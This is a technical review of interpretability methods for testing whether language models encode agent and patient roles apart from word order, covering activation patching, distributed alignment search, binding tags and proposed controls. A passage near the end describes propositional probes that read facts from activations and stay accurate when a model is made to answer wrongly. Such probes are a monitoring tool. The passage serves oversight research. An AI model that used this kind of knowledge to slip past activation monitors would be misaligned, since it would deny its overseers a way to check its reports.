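Ordinary patching takes one activation from each prompt. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated one of the activations by applying this difference to the other, then repeated the exchanges across all layers and tokens. The results almost exactly matched those from ordinary patching:

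| Model | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

Exchanging activations has little effect at most combinations of layer and token, which makes it easier for the formula to match the exchange closely. But even if only a tenth of the combinations mattered and all the error fell on them, their average error would be about 0.01 in OLMo-2-13B. The formula therefore reproduces the change that matters for the answer.

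However, this experiment changes who fills the subject role and leaves the student as the object, so it doesn't test role exchange. Like other filler exchanges, it is also compatible with a pair code. The task doesn't require the model to represent who saw whom, either. The first sentence mentions two people and the second repeats one of them, so a model with only a list of concepts, without roles, could answer by naming the other person.

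The move from the subject to the final token is also what we would expect if the model simply carries the answer forward until it has to produce it. A role exchange would need "the student will see the linguist" as the source, followed by a question such as "Who saw someone?". Under a tensor code, the predicted difference would then involve both roles:

h_source − h_base ≈ W vec[(f_student − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject + (f_linguist − f_student) ⊗ r_object]

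With the linguist in both sentences, so that only the roles change, this reduces to the swap difference derived earlier.

### Learning which part to exchange

A complete activation encodes the fillers, their roles, the sentence's construction and much else. To exchange only the roles, researchers have to find the part of the activation that encodes them, and that part may not correspond to particular numbers in the activation.

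Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and": its output is true only when both inputs are 1. It has two hidden numbers, and each mixes the two inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we want to replace the first input of (0, 1) with the 1 from (1, 1). The output should become true, but copying h₁ from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8. The first input is stored along the direction (0.94, 0.34), so copying h₁ alone transfers only part of that input's value.

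Distributed alignment search learns such a direction. In its simplest form, it has one vector, a, of length 1:

h_patched = h_base + (a · h_source − a · h_base) a

The formula replaces the base's value along a with the source's value and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. In the small network, a = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". A source of (1, 0) gives the same result. Neither (0, 1) nor (1, 0) produces "true" by itself, so the exchange can't have worked by copying the source's answer.

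To exchange a subspace with several dimensions, researchers replace a with a matrix P whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

h_patched = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

They find P by training on many exchanges, with the language model's own weights fixed. The usual objective is to minimise

L = −Σ log p(y* | base prompt, h_patched)

where y* is the answer that the causal model predicts after the exchange. For a role exchange from "The lawyer treated the doctor" into "The doctor treated the lawyer", y* is "lawyer" for the first question and "doctor" for the second.

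Under a tensor code, the direction of a role swap depends on the two people involved, so one learned direction can work perfectly for one pair and fail for the next. Completely exchanging the roles for n pairs whose filler differences are linearly independent takes at least n dimensions. Researchers can try several numbers of dimensions, or use the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns the number during training.

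A subspace with high interchange accuracy may encode something other than the variable it was tested for. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with 100% interchange accuracy for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split this subspace almost completely into two parts that recorded which words were present, rather than the relation between them.

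The same could happen with roles. A subspace that seems to encode "the doctor is the agent" might contain one part for the first noun and another for the second. To check, researchers can repeat this study's second search, training it to exchange a noun's identity within the supposed role subspace. If it succeeds, the subspace encodes the nouns that fill the roles. In a separate experiment on whether two objects were the same, the search did not find the objects' identities, so the check doesn't reject every learned subspace.

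### Training on one construction and testing on another

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) is a good example of how to test whether a learned subspace generalises. In linguistics, a "filler" is a phrase that appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes at the start of its clause, leaving a gap after the verb. This report uses "filler" in a different sense.

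"I know who the man liked" can end after "liked" because "who" is the verb's object, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the model's activations that transfers this difference between sentences. When they copied the value along that direction from the "who" sentence into the "that" sentence, a successful exchange made a full stop more likely than "him".

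They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on a single construction and tested on the others, and also trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. Each training set came from 200 sentences and their minimal pairs, and the main tests used 400 held-out sentences. They tried every layer and every word from the first difference onwards.

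Two control tasks tested whether the direction had a simpler effect. In one, the model had to predict "is" or "are" after subjects such as "the boy" and "the boys", which involves grammar but no gap. The other used ordinary sentences in which the verb either needs an object or doesn't, so the expected continuations were again "him" and a full stop. A direction that only made full stops more likely would change the answers in this task too.

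In single-clause sentences, transfer to the held-out constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. Embedded questions and relative clauses benefited less from training on other constructions. Transfer also tended to be weaker when the displaced phrase changed from a person to a thing, even though the grammar is the same.

Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences shows the effect of the model attending only to earlier words. Transfer worked at the first few words, where the two sentence types look alike, then dropped at the first verb, where it became clear that another clause was coming. It recovered towards the last verb, where the gap could finally appear.

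For roles, one can train on active and passive sentences and test on clefts and relative clauses. A control with the same answer words could be "The doctor was tall and the lawyer was short", followed by "Who was tall?". Exchanging the agent and patient roles should not change the answer, but an edit that simply favours "lawyer" would.

Transfer between constructions isn't enough to show that roles are separate from fillers, because a model with a separate vector for each role-filler pair could use the same vectors in every construction. The test therefore also needs new people. The subspace must be large enough to hold the differences between these new fillers, or a failure to transfer will be hard to interpret.

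An earlier method changed grammatical information without a source sentence. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, trained classifiers to recognise whether a word was inside a relative clause, then reversed the activation along the directions the classifiers used. In BERT-base, edits along directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected the model's choice between "is" and "are" in sentences with other types. All layers contained the information, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. As a control, the researchers made the same edit in ten random subspaces, which is also suitable for testing a learned role subspace.

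### Can a learned subspace mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that an exchange can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

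Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Exchanging h₃ correctly changes the output to 5. Exchanging along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally also changes the output to 5, because the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in h₁ has activated h₂, although the network ordinarily uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to produce its answer.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a text mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They tried to exchange the information about which name came first, so that the model would choose "John" instead. They searched for a direction in the residual stream and another in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

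The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the average preference is gone, and above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that does not affect the next step. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect three attention heads important for this task.

| What the exchange copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
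|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction appears to have a considerable effect, but copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminates most of the apparent effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this problem because, at a given token, all earlier updates pass through it.

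In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. They see the results as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the check for disconnected parts can reject a sound direction. Everyone agrees that the h₃ direction in the copying network carries the signal. But when they removed its disconnected part, exchanging activations along the rest gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

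That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as the exchange formula requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on the hidden numbers only along (0, 2, 1), and only that part of each direction remains. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that the check rejects the sound direction, but the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The check has more information available in GPT-2, where the next step depends on hundreds of dimensions.

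The rest of the reply, on standards of evidence, is more persuasive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard 4% accuracy as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of the original answers right. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can look large when little has changed. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name halves, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the graded measure because several components may each contribute part of an answer. Reporting both measures addresses both concerns.

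Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment for learning a separate direction for each pair of facts, because such a direction might only return the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiment with names. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated that experiment, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the teams disagree much more about interpretation than about results.

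Exchanges in the residual stream still need a comparison with the whole activation. In the table, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a part can outdo the whole. As a first approximation, when an activation consists of parts at right angles to each other, their effects add up:

effect of the whole = effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

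Exchanging a learned part of the activation can have a larger effect than exchanging the whole activation only if exchanging the rest shifts the answer back, here by about 17 percentage points. The larger effect doesn't mean that the learned part represents the concept more purely, because the standard training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer, so training favors directions with exaggerated effects. In one model, exchanging such a direction at the last site before the output shifted the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input.

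Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions had larger effects than the whole activation at most sites inside the models too, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Intervening in the residual stream is therefore not enough to prevent this. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces.

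For the doctor and lawyer pair, this would mean training the exchange to bring the log-odds from +8.75 to −2.38, the value after the real swapped sentence, instead of making "lawyer" as probable as possible. A learned subspace that moves the answer much further than the full opposite-role patch at the same site, or works where that patch does nothing, is poor evidence that the model normally stores roles there.

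### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to separate the activation into parts. A more flexible map could find roles that are encoded non-linearly, but it could also create the relationship it is supposed to detect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has an activation that produces it.

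If the activation at the full stop preserves every word in order, a powerful enough map can itself identify the agent and produce an activation that makes the model give the required answer. The exchange then succeeds because the map, rather than the model, has done the grammatical analysis.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on prompts like the one about Mary and John. A non-linear map achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. It also worked, though less accurately, in fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in a larger model, and only once it was fully trained. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with that model's performance during training.

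This favours linear maps for role experiments, although they too can fit accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to untrained networks, it failed to raise accuracy in small networks but succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The residual stream of a large language model has thousands of dimensions, so a linear map fitted to a few hundred similar sentences may also find accidental solutions.

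The appropriate control is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the language model with random weights, using the same map, number of dimensions and training sentences. If the untrained copy reaches similar accuracy, the result is evidence about the map, not about what the model learned. Researchers can also test the learned map on new entities and constructions. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unfamiliar sentences.

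## Telling a role signal from an order signal

If swapping activations between "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" reverses the model's answer, the swap may have moved an order signal (information about where a word came in the text) instead of the roles. The model might name the lawyer only because the activation now marks the lawyer as "mentioned first".

Most of the evidence on order signals comes from a related task, in which a model reads something like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and has to remember which food goes with which person. This differs from identifying the part each participant plays in one event. But models often match the people and foods by their order in the text, so what looks like a role signal may also be an order signal.

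### Binding tags

As described earlier, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models add a tag to each concept to mark which things belong together. Their main texts place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. People and countries have separate sets of tags:

activation at the k-th person = f(person) + b_person(k)

activation at the k-th country = f'(country) + b_country(k)

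Here f and f' give the vectors for the concepts, and a person and country that belong together have the same number, k.

The first experiments exchanged activations between texts about different people and countries, mainly in LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model. The activations at the other names and countries were held fixed so that a change at one could not spread to the next. Replacing the first country's activation made the model give the new country's capital for the first person, while it still answered correctly about the second. Replacing the first person's activation as well made the model link the new person to the new country, and it spread its predictions about evenly when asked about the old person. The tag account predicts these results, but many codes would allow fillers to be exchanged in this way.

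The next experiment changed the tags and kept the concepts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples:

Δ = average activation of the second person − average activation of the first person

Many different names appear in both places, so the concepts should cancel out. Adding Δ to the first person and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags. The same procedure works for countries. The table shows accuracy measured against the original text, so a score near zero means the model gave the swapped answers.

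| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out when combined. That would be very unlikely if the edits were just damaging the model. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

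But Δ is defined as the difference between people mentioned second and people mentioned first, so the results are what we would expect if the tags meant "first" and "second". Feng and Steinhardt did test whether position matters. Their models add position information inside the attention calculation at every layer, so the researchers could make an activation appear to come from elsewhere in the text. Moving the two people's apparent positions past each other hardly changed the answers, and doing the same with the countries produced only a slight preference for whichever came later. So the models don't match people to countries by apparent position when they answer, but they could still have encoded the order of mention in the tags while reading.

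Tags also transferred between differently worded tasks. In texts with three people, tag differences taken from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87% accuracy in the original task, compared with 88% for the task's own differences and 33% for guessing. So the tags don't depend on each person sharing a sentence with their country, but the first person is paired with the first country in both wordings.

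The same method would mislead someone looking for a role vector. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average patient from the average agent in active sentences. Let x be the average activation at the first noun, y_patient the average at the second noun of an active sentence, and y_agent the average at the second noun of a passive one. Then:

active sentences give x − y_patient

passive sentences give y_agent − x

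the average of the two is (y_agent − y_patient) / 2

In active sentences alone, the difference between agents and patients mixes role with everything else that distinguishes first nouns from second nouns. Averaging this difference over active and passive sentences removes the effect of order. This suits a model with backward-only attention, since the first noun's activation can't show whether a passive is coming. But the result is only half the difference between agents and patients at the second noun, so it may be too weak to change an answer if added without rescaling. The difference may also reflect the words "by the", which come before the agent in passives, so the second nouns should come from clefts as well as passives.

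### A direction for order of mention

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked directly for an order signal. Each text listed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with, for example, coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with a prompt such as "Box Z contains the". The researchers took the activation at the box's letter in the prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

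They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The method was imprecise. In this example, three steps also gave "map", and four steps skipped an item and gave "string". On average, though, the number of steps matched how far down the list the favoured object was. The team found similar results in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

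A direction like this could encode the number of words before the box instead of the box's place in the list. To check, Dai and colleagues put phrases of different lengths in front of the text, which shifted every box without changing the order. Each box's position along the direction correlated strongly with its order and hardly at all with the length of the phrase. They also repeated a fixed pair earlier in the text to compare boxes with the same word position but different places in the list, and the boxes still fell in list order along the direction.

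In another control, which is particularly useful for role experiments, the researchers rewrote the text so that it no longer placed the objects in the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The model had nothing to bind, but the positions of an object and the box next to it in the list were still closely correlated along the direction, only slightly less than before, so the direction mainly encodes order.

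One control for roles is a text that mentions two people without an event between them, such as "There was a doctor in the room, and there was a lawyer in the hall". If a supposed agent direction separates the two nouns as well in this text as in "The doctor treated the lawyer", it probably encodes the order of the nouns instead of their roles.

### Three signals behind one answer

Order is only one of the signals that models use. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three signals that a model could use to answer a question such as "What does Ann love?" They call a set of things that belong together, such as Ann and ale, a group.

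- A positional signal records the group's place in the list, such as "second group".
- A lexical signal records the word in the question, "Ann", and the model looks for the group containing it.
- A reflexive signal points directly to the word that is the answer.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers wrote pairs of prompts for which the three answers differ. The base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They ran the model on the base prompt but replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the source prompt.

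| Signal in the copied activation | What it contains | Answer it predicts in the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, the last token contains the signals at layers 16 to 18 and the answer itself after that. Copying it at a later layer would produce "pie" whatever signal the model had used, so in each model the researchers made the exchange at the last layer before the answer appears.

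The reflexive signal is still in doubt, because a pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" predict the same output. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the base prompt. At the chosen layer the model did not answer "cod", as we would expect if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to, but one layer later it answered "cod". Role experiments that exchange activations near the end of a prompt could use the same test to check whether the exchange is just copying an answer.

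The reflexive signal exists because attention runs only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't include "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name with "tea" attached to it. Instead, it copies a pointer to Tim into the activation at "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to Tim. In Gemma-2-2B, the reflexive information at the words in the list matters at layers 6 to 12, earlier than the positional and lexical information, which matters at layers 12 to 19. Blocking attention at layers 8 to 12 from the question's word to its earlier mention and the token after that mention reduced accuracy on such questions to 6%.

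In "The doctor treated the lawyer", a model could likewise store the role of "doctor" at a later token, as a pointer to "doctor" together with the role. This is speculation, but because of this possibility, finding no agent tag at "doctor" is weak evidence against a role code.

How much each signal contributes depends on the length of the list. Earlier researchers used two or three groups and found that order alone explained the answers well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number from 3 to 20 in two models. The positional signal stayed strong for the first and last groups but weakened in the middle as the list grew. With 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, and many of the others came from groups near the position it indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals compensated. The model relied mainly on the reflexive signal if the answer came first in its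 group, mainly on the lexical signal if it came last, and on both if it came in between.

The researchers summarised this in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × bell curve centred on the positional group + w_lex if i is the lexical group + w_ref if i is the reflexive group

They fitted the weights and the width of the curve to Gemma-2-2B's answers, then measured how similar the formula's predicted probabilities were to the model's on a scale from 0 to 1. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. Always predicting the positional group scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

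If role questions depend on order in the same way, we should worry most about sentences with two participants, because one participant is always first and the other last. Long prompts may make the problem worse. When the researchers separated the groups with unrelated sentences, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal lost influence and the positional signal gained a little.

However, these tasks never required a model to distinguish two participants of the same kind within a group. Ann is a person and ale is a drink, so once a model has found the right group, it can use the question's wording to choose between them without representing who loves what. "The doctor treated the lawyer" is harder in this respect, since either person could be the answer to "Who treated someone?"

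### A grid of entities and relations

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) report the result closest to a role code. They studied texts of several sentences in which each entity has several relations to different attributes, such as a text that gives both the home and the job of Alice and of Bob. In their account, the model stores each attribute in a cell of a grid, with the entity's number and the relation's number as coordinates. Bob's job would be in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2.

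They found the grid by predicting both numbers from the activation at each attribute with partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions that best predict the labels. The activations formed a grid when projected onto these directions, and a linear readout recovered both numbers in two model families and several subject areas. The grids for different texts differed by a constant shift, which let the researchers transfer them from one text to another. Changing an activation within the subspace spanned by these directions systematically changed the model's answers about relations, and disrupting the subspace made its answers worse.

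A grid could solve the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", where agent and patient labels alone don't show who loves whom. An event tag alone wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. With both coordinates, John is in the cell for event 1 and agent, Mary is in the cell for event 1 and patient, and so on. If the two coordinates simply add at each noun, this is the added-tag code from earlier with a second tag.

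The relation coordinate might represent order in the text instead of a relation. If every person's home comes before their job, relation 2 could mean "job" or "the second thing mentioned about this person". To separate the two, the order could vary within a text, as in "Alice lives in Laos and works as a nurse. Bob works as a judge and lives in Peru". "Judge" should share a coordinate with "nurse" if the grid records relations, and with "Laos" if it records order. The same test would work with agents and patients if one of the two events were described in the passive voice.

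### How models retrieve and learn the tags

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how language models handle text that changes which things belong together. In their prompt, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The model then reads the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and has to answer what Box R contains. It could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or keep the original record and work out the effect of the swap when it needs an answer.

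Their exchanges in Gemma and Llama models favour the second account. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the answer, "sock", went almost directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through an updated record at the swap. In that model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The whole model reached 100%, and random sets of 38 heads reached 34%.

They then copied only the attention weights of one group of heads from a second prompt, which listed Box S first and Box R second. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had the same arrangement but different objects, and the logit of that prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore help determine where the model attends, and don't carry the object itself.

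The choice may depend on order in more than one way. The second prompt also reversed the order of the boxes in the instruction, to "Box R and Box S". A head that read the box named second in the instruction would read Box R in the original prompt, which also leads to "rabbit".

A model with the order code described earlier would treat roles similarly. An exchange at the full stop would then move order and construction, even if the model always answers role questions correctly.

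Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see when binding tags develop. Each input gave two entity-attribute pairs and repeated one entity, like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network had to produce "tall". One of their exchanges separates order from binding very clearly:

- Prompt 1: Alice friendly Bob tall Alice
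- Prompt 2: Bob tall Alice friendly Alice

The right answer to both prompts is "friendly", because only the order of the pairs has changed. But copying the output of certain heads from the first prompt into the second shifted the answer towards "tall". This would not have happened if the tag recorded only that Alice goes with "friendly". The copied output marked the first pair, which is Bob's in the second prompt, so the binding tag in these networks was an order signal.

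The training data determined how strongly a network relied on tags. Li and Webb measured how often swapping the average tags made the network give the other entity's attribute. If any word could be an entity or an attribute during training, the swap had this effect 100% of the time, compared with 44% if each word was always one or the other.

They found a larger effect in a task with patterns such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "cat dog dog" (ABB). Swapping the average vectors for A and B changed the answer 98% of the time when words could fill either position, but almost never when each word had a fixed position. Accuracy on ordinary test examples didn't reveal this difference because it was close to the maximum in both cases. But the successful swaps don't show that the networks represent roles separately from order, because A is by definition whichever word comes first.

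This suggests that tests of language models should include nouns that are common as both agents and patients, and compare them with nouns that appear mostly in one role. A model may use a general role code for "doctor" and "lawyer" but learn a separate representation for "victim" as a patient.

### Propositional probes

Researchers can also use binding tags to read complete facts from a model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a probe that lists facts such as "Greg works as a nurse" and "Laura works as a physicist". Linear probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text, and a second step matches those that belong together.

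The second step needs the part of the activation that contains the tags, called the binding subspace. The researchers found it in Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, as follows:

1. Take a text with two people and two countries, and move each pair of tags to its midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so its probability for the right country should be about 0.5.
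2. Add a small vector x to the first person and y to the first country, and subtract the same vectors from the second person and country.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right country.
4. Calculate H, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to x and y. Its large values correspond to pairs of directions that restore the link between person and country.
5. Keep the strongest directions in H.

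The top 50 of 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap who lived where. The same dimensions also worked for a third person, although the researchers had calculated them from texts with only two. Distributed alignment search, also trained on two-person texts, found subspaces that swapped the first two people but not the second and third. A subspace can therefore pass an exchange test on the positions used in training and still miss most of the binding code.

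To decide whether two words belong together, the probe multiplies their activations within the subspace:

d(s, t) = sᵀ U S² Uᵀ t

Here s and t are the two activations, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. The probe links each country, job or food to the name with the highest score.

Feng and colleagues trained the probe on simple templates, then tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. Each text contains six facts. "Exact" is the share of texts for which the method listed all six facts and no others. "Overlap" is the number of facts in both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number in at least one of them.

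| Test | Probe: exact | Asking the model: exact | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

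Asking the model works better than using the probe under normal conditions, but the probe is much less affected when something makes the model answer wrongly. Role information would help with this kind of monitoring.

The team also checked whether the probe was tracking the order of names and countries rather than who lives where. Adding words between a name and its country made no difference. The probe also did well on four arrangements of names and countries, including "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives". It did badly on texts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends, then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". It got only 44% of these completely right. Always matching the first name to the first country would score 0%, and choosing a name at random for each country would score 25%. So the subspace contains some information about who lives where, mixed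 with a strong order signal. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so the order signal probably comes from the model as well as from the method.

These probes can't yet identify agents and patients. They rely on the type of word to determine the relation, for example by treating a country as the place where someone lives. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", both words refer to people, so their type doesn't show which is the agent. The score d(s, t) is also symmetric, so swapping doctor and lawyer doesn't change it. At best, it can show that they took part in the same event. Feng and colleagues mention role-filler binding as something future probes would need.

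### Setting order against role

Separating the two signals requires source sentences that change one without the other. In this example, the base is "The doctor treated the lawyer," and a researcher has found a subspace that seems to contain the roles. After each exchange, the researcher asks the model "Who treated someone?" and "Who was mentioned first?" The predictions below follow from the hypotheses and list the two answers in that order.

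| Source | Compared with the base | If the exchange moves roles | If it moves order | If it moves order and construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was the doctor that treated the lawyer. | Same order, same roles | doctor, doctor | doctor, doctor | doctor, doctor |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Same order, opposite roles | lawyer, doctor | doctor, doctor | lawyer, doctor |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Opposite order, same roles | doctor, doctor | lawyer, lawyer | doctor, lawyer |
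| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Opposite order, opposite roles | lawyer, doctor | lawyer, lawyer | lawyer, lawyer |

In the second and third rows, the first question distinguishes a role signal from a signal of order alone. It can't detect a subspace that contains both order and construction, because the model can work out the source's roles from those two facts. The second question can, because exchanging roles should leave "doctor" as the first person mentioned, but exchanging order should not.

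An unchanged answer to the second question means little if the model gets it from somewhere else, such as the nouns themselves. The researcher should therefore copy the complete activation from "The lawyer treated the doctor" at the same site and check that the model's answer about who was mentioned first changes. If it doesn't, the exchange has to include more tokens.

The four sources also make it possible to measure the two effects separately. Let a, b, c and d be the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" on the first question after exchanges with the four sources, from top to bottom:

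role effect = (a + c − b − d) / 2

order effect = (a + b − c − d) / 2

An experiment with only active sentences can measure only a − d, the sum of the two effects. Suppose the log-odds for the four sources are 8, 6, −1 and −3. The role effect is then 2 and the order effect is 9, but the experiment would show only the difference of 11 between the first and fourth sources, which looks like a strong exchange of roles.

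These formulas have the same limitation as the first question, since a subspace that encodes order and construction can also produce a large role effect. Copying the complete activation doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, because it carries over everything the model needs to work out the source's roles. The design is informative only when the researcher exchanges part of the activation, and the researcher should learn which part to exchange from all four kinds of source. Training the search only on active role-swapped pairs would not favor a subspace for roles over one for order.

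A variation that follows Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method tests which signal the model uses to find its answer. The base is again "The doctor treated the lawyer", with the question "Who treated someone?", but the source, "The pilot was treated by the judge", has different people. The exchange takes place at the last token of the prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer.

| Question after the source | Source answer | If the model looks for a role | If it looks for a place in the order | If the exchange copied the answer |
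|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was treated? | pilot (patient, first) | lawyer | doctor | pilot |
| Who treated someone? | judge (agent, second) | doctor | lawyer | judge |

Identifying a role signal requires both questions. The model normally answers "doctor" to both, so each hypothesis predicts one changed answer and one unchanged answer. An exchange that has no effect would produce "doctor" both times. A pointer to "pilot" or "judge" would have no target, because neither word is in the base sentence.

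## Steering and ablation tests with matched controls

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation and ablation removes one, so neither requires copying activations from a second sentence. Both tests need matched controls, which change the activation by the same amount but should not change the roles. Dawlah and colleagues ran both tests on three models to find out whether one small, readable part of the residual stream contains role-filler bindings.

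### The verbalizable workspace

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. For each layer ℓ, they averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

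J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

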